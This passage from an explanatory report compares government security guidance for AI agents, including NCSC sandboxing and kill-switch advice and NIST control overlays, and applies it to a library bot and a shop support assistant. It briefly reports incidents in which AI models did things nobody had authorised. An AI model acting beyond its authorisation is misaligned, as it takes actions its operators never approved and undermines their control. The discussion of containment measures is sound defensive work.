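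The agencies are stricter than the order of work above in one respect, advising organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Read literally, this might rule out any support assistant that handles addresses. The advice seems right for an assistant that can issue refunds on its own judgement, but too strict for one that can only read data and checks the customer's identity each time, since a customer who misleads it sees only his own order. David C gives more flexible advice, that a language model may be the wrong choice for a system that cannot tolerate the risk left after its safeguards. The agencies likewise suggest that some repetitive work needs a simpler tool, or that the organisation could stop doing it.

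The NCSC issued its advice in August 2026, after several incidents in which AI models did things nobody had authorised. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the advice starts with how much autonomy a system needs. For higher-risk agents, it recommends a sandbox (an isolated environment) with network connections denied by default where possible. It also calls for short-lived credentials and a way to halt the agent immediately. The advice fits the third column well, though it is interim and the NCSC is still writing the formal version. It is less useful to the library, whose assistant takes no actions.

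NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* (2025) is a project to adapt its general catalogue of security controls to particular types of AI deployment. The project took its present name in October 2026, after an executive order changed the government's terminology. The planned overlays cover generative assistants, predictive systems, single agents, groups of agents and AI developers. NIST has posted only one draft, a January 2026 outline for predictive systems. The planned categories would group the library's bot with the shop's assistant, although only the shop's can reach strangers' records. An overlay for assistants would therefore need to distinguish them by data reach before either developer could use it to decide where to start.
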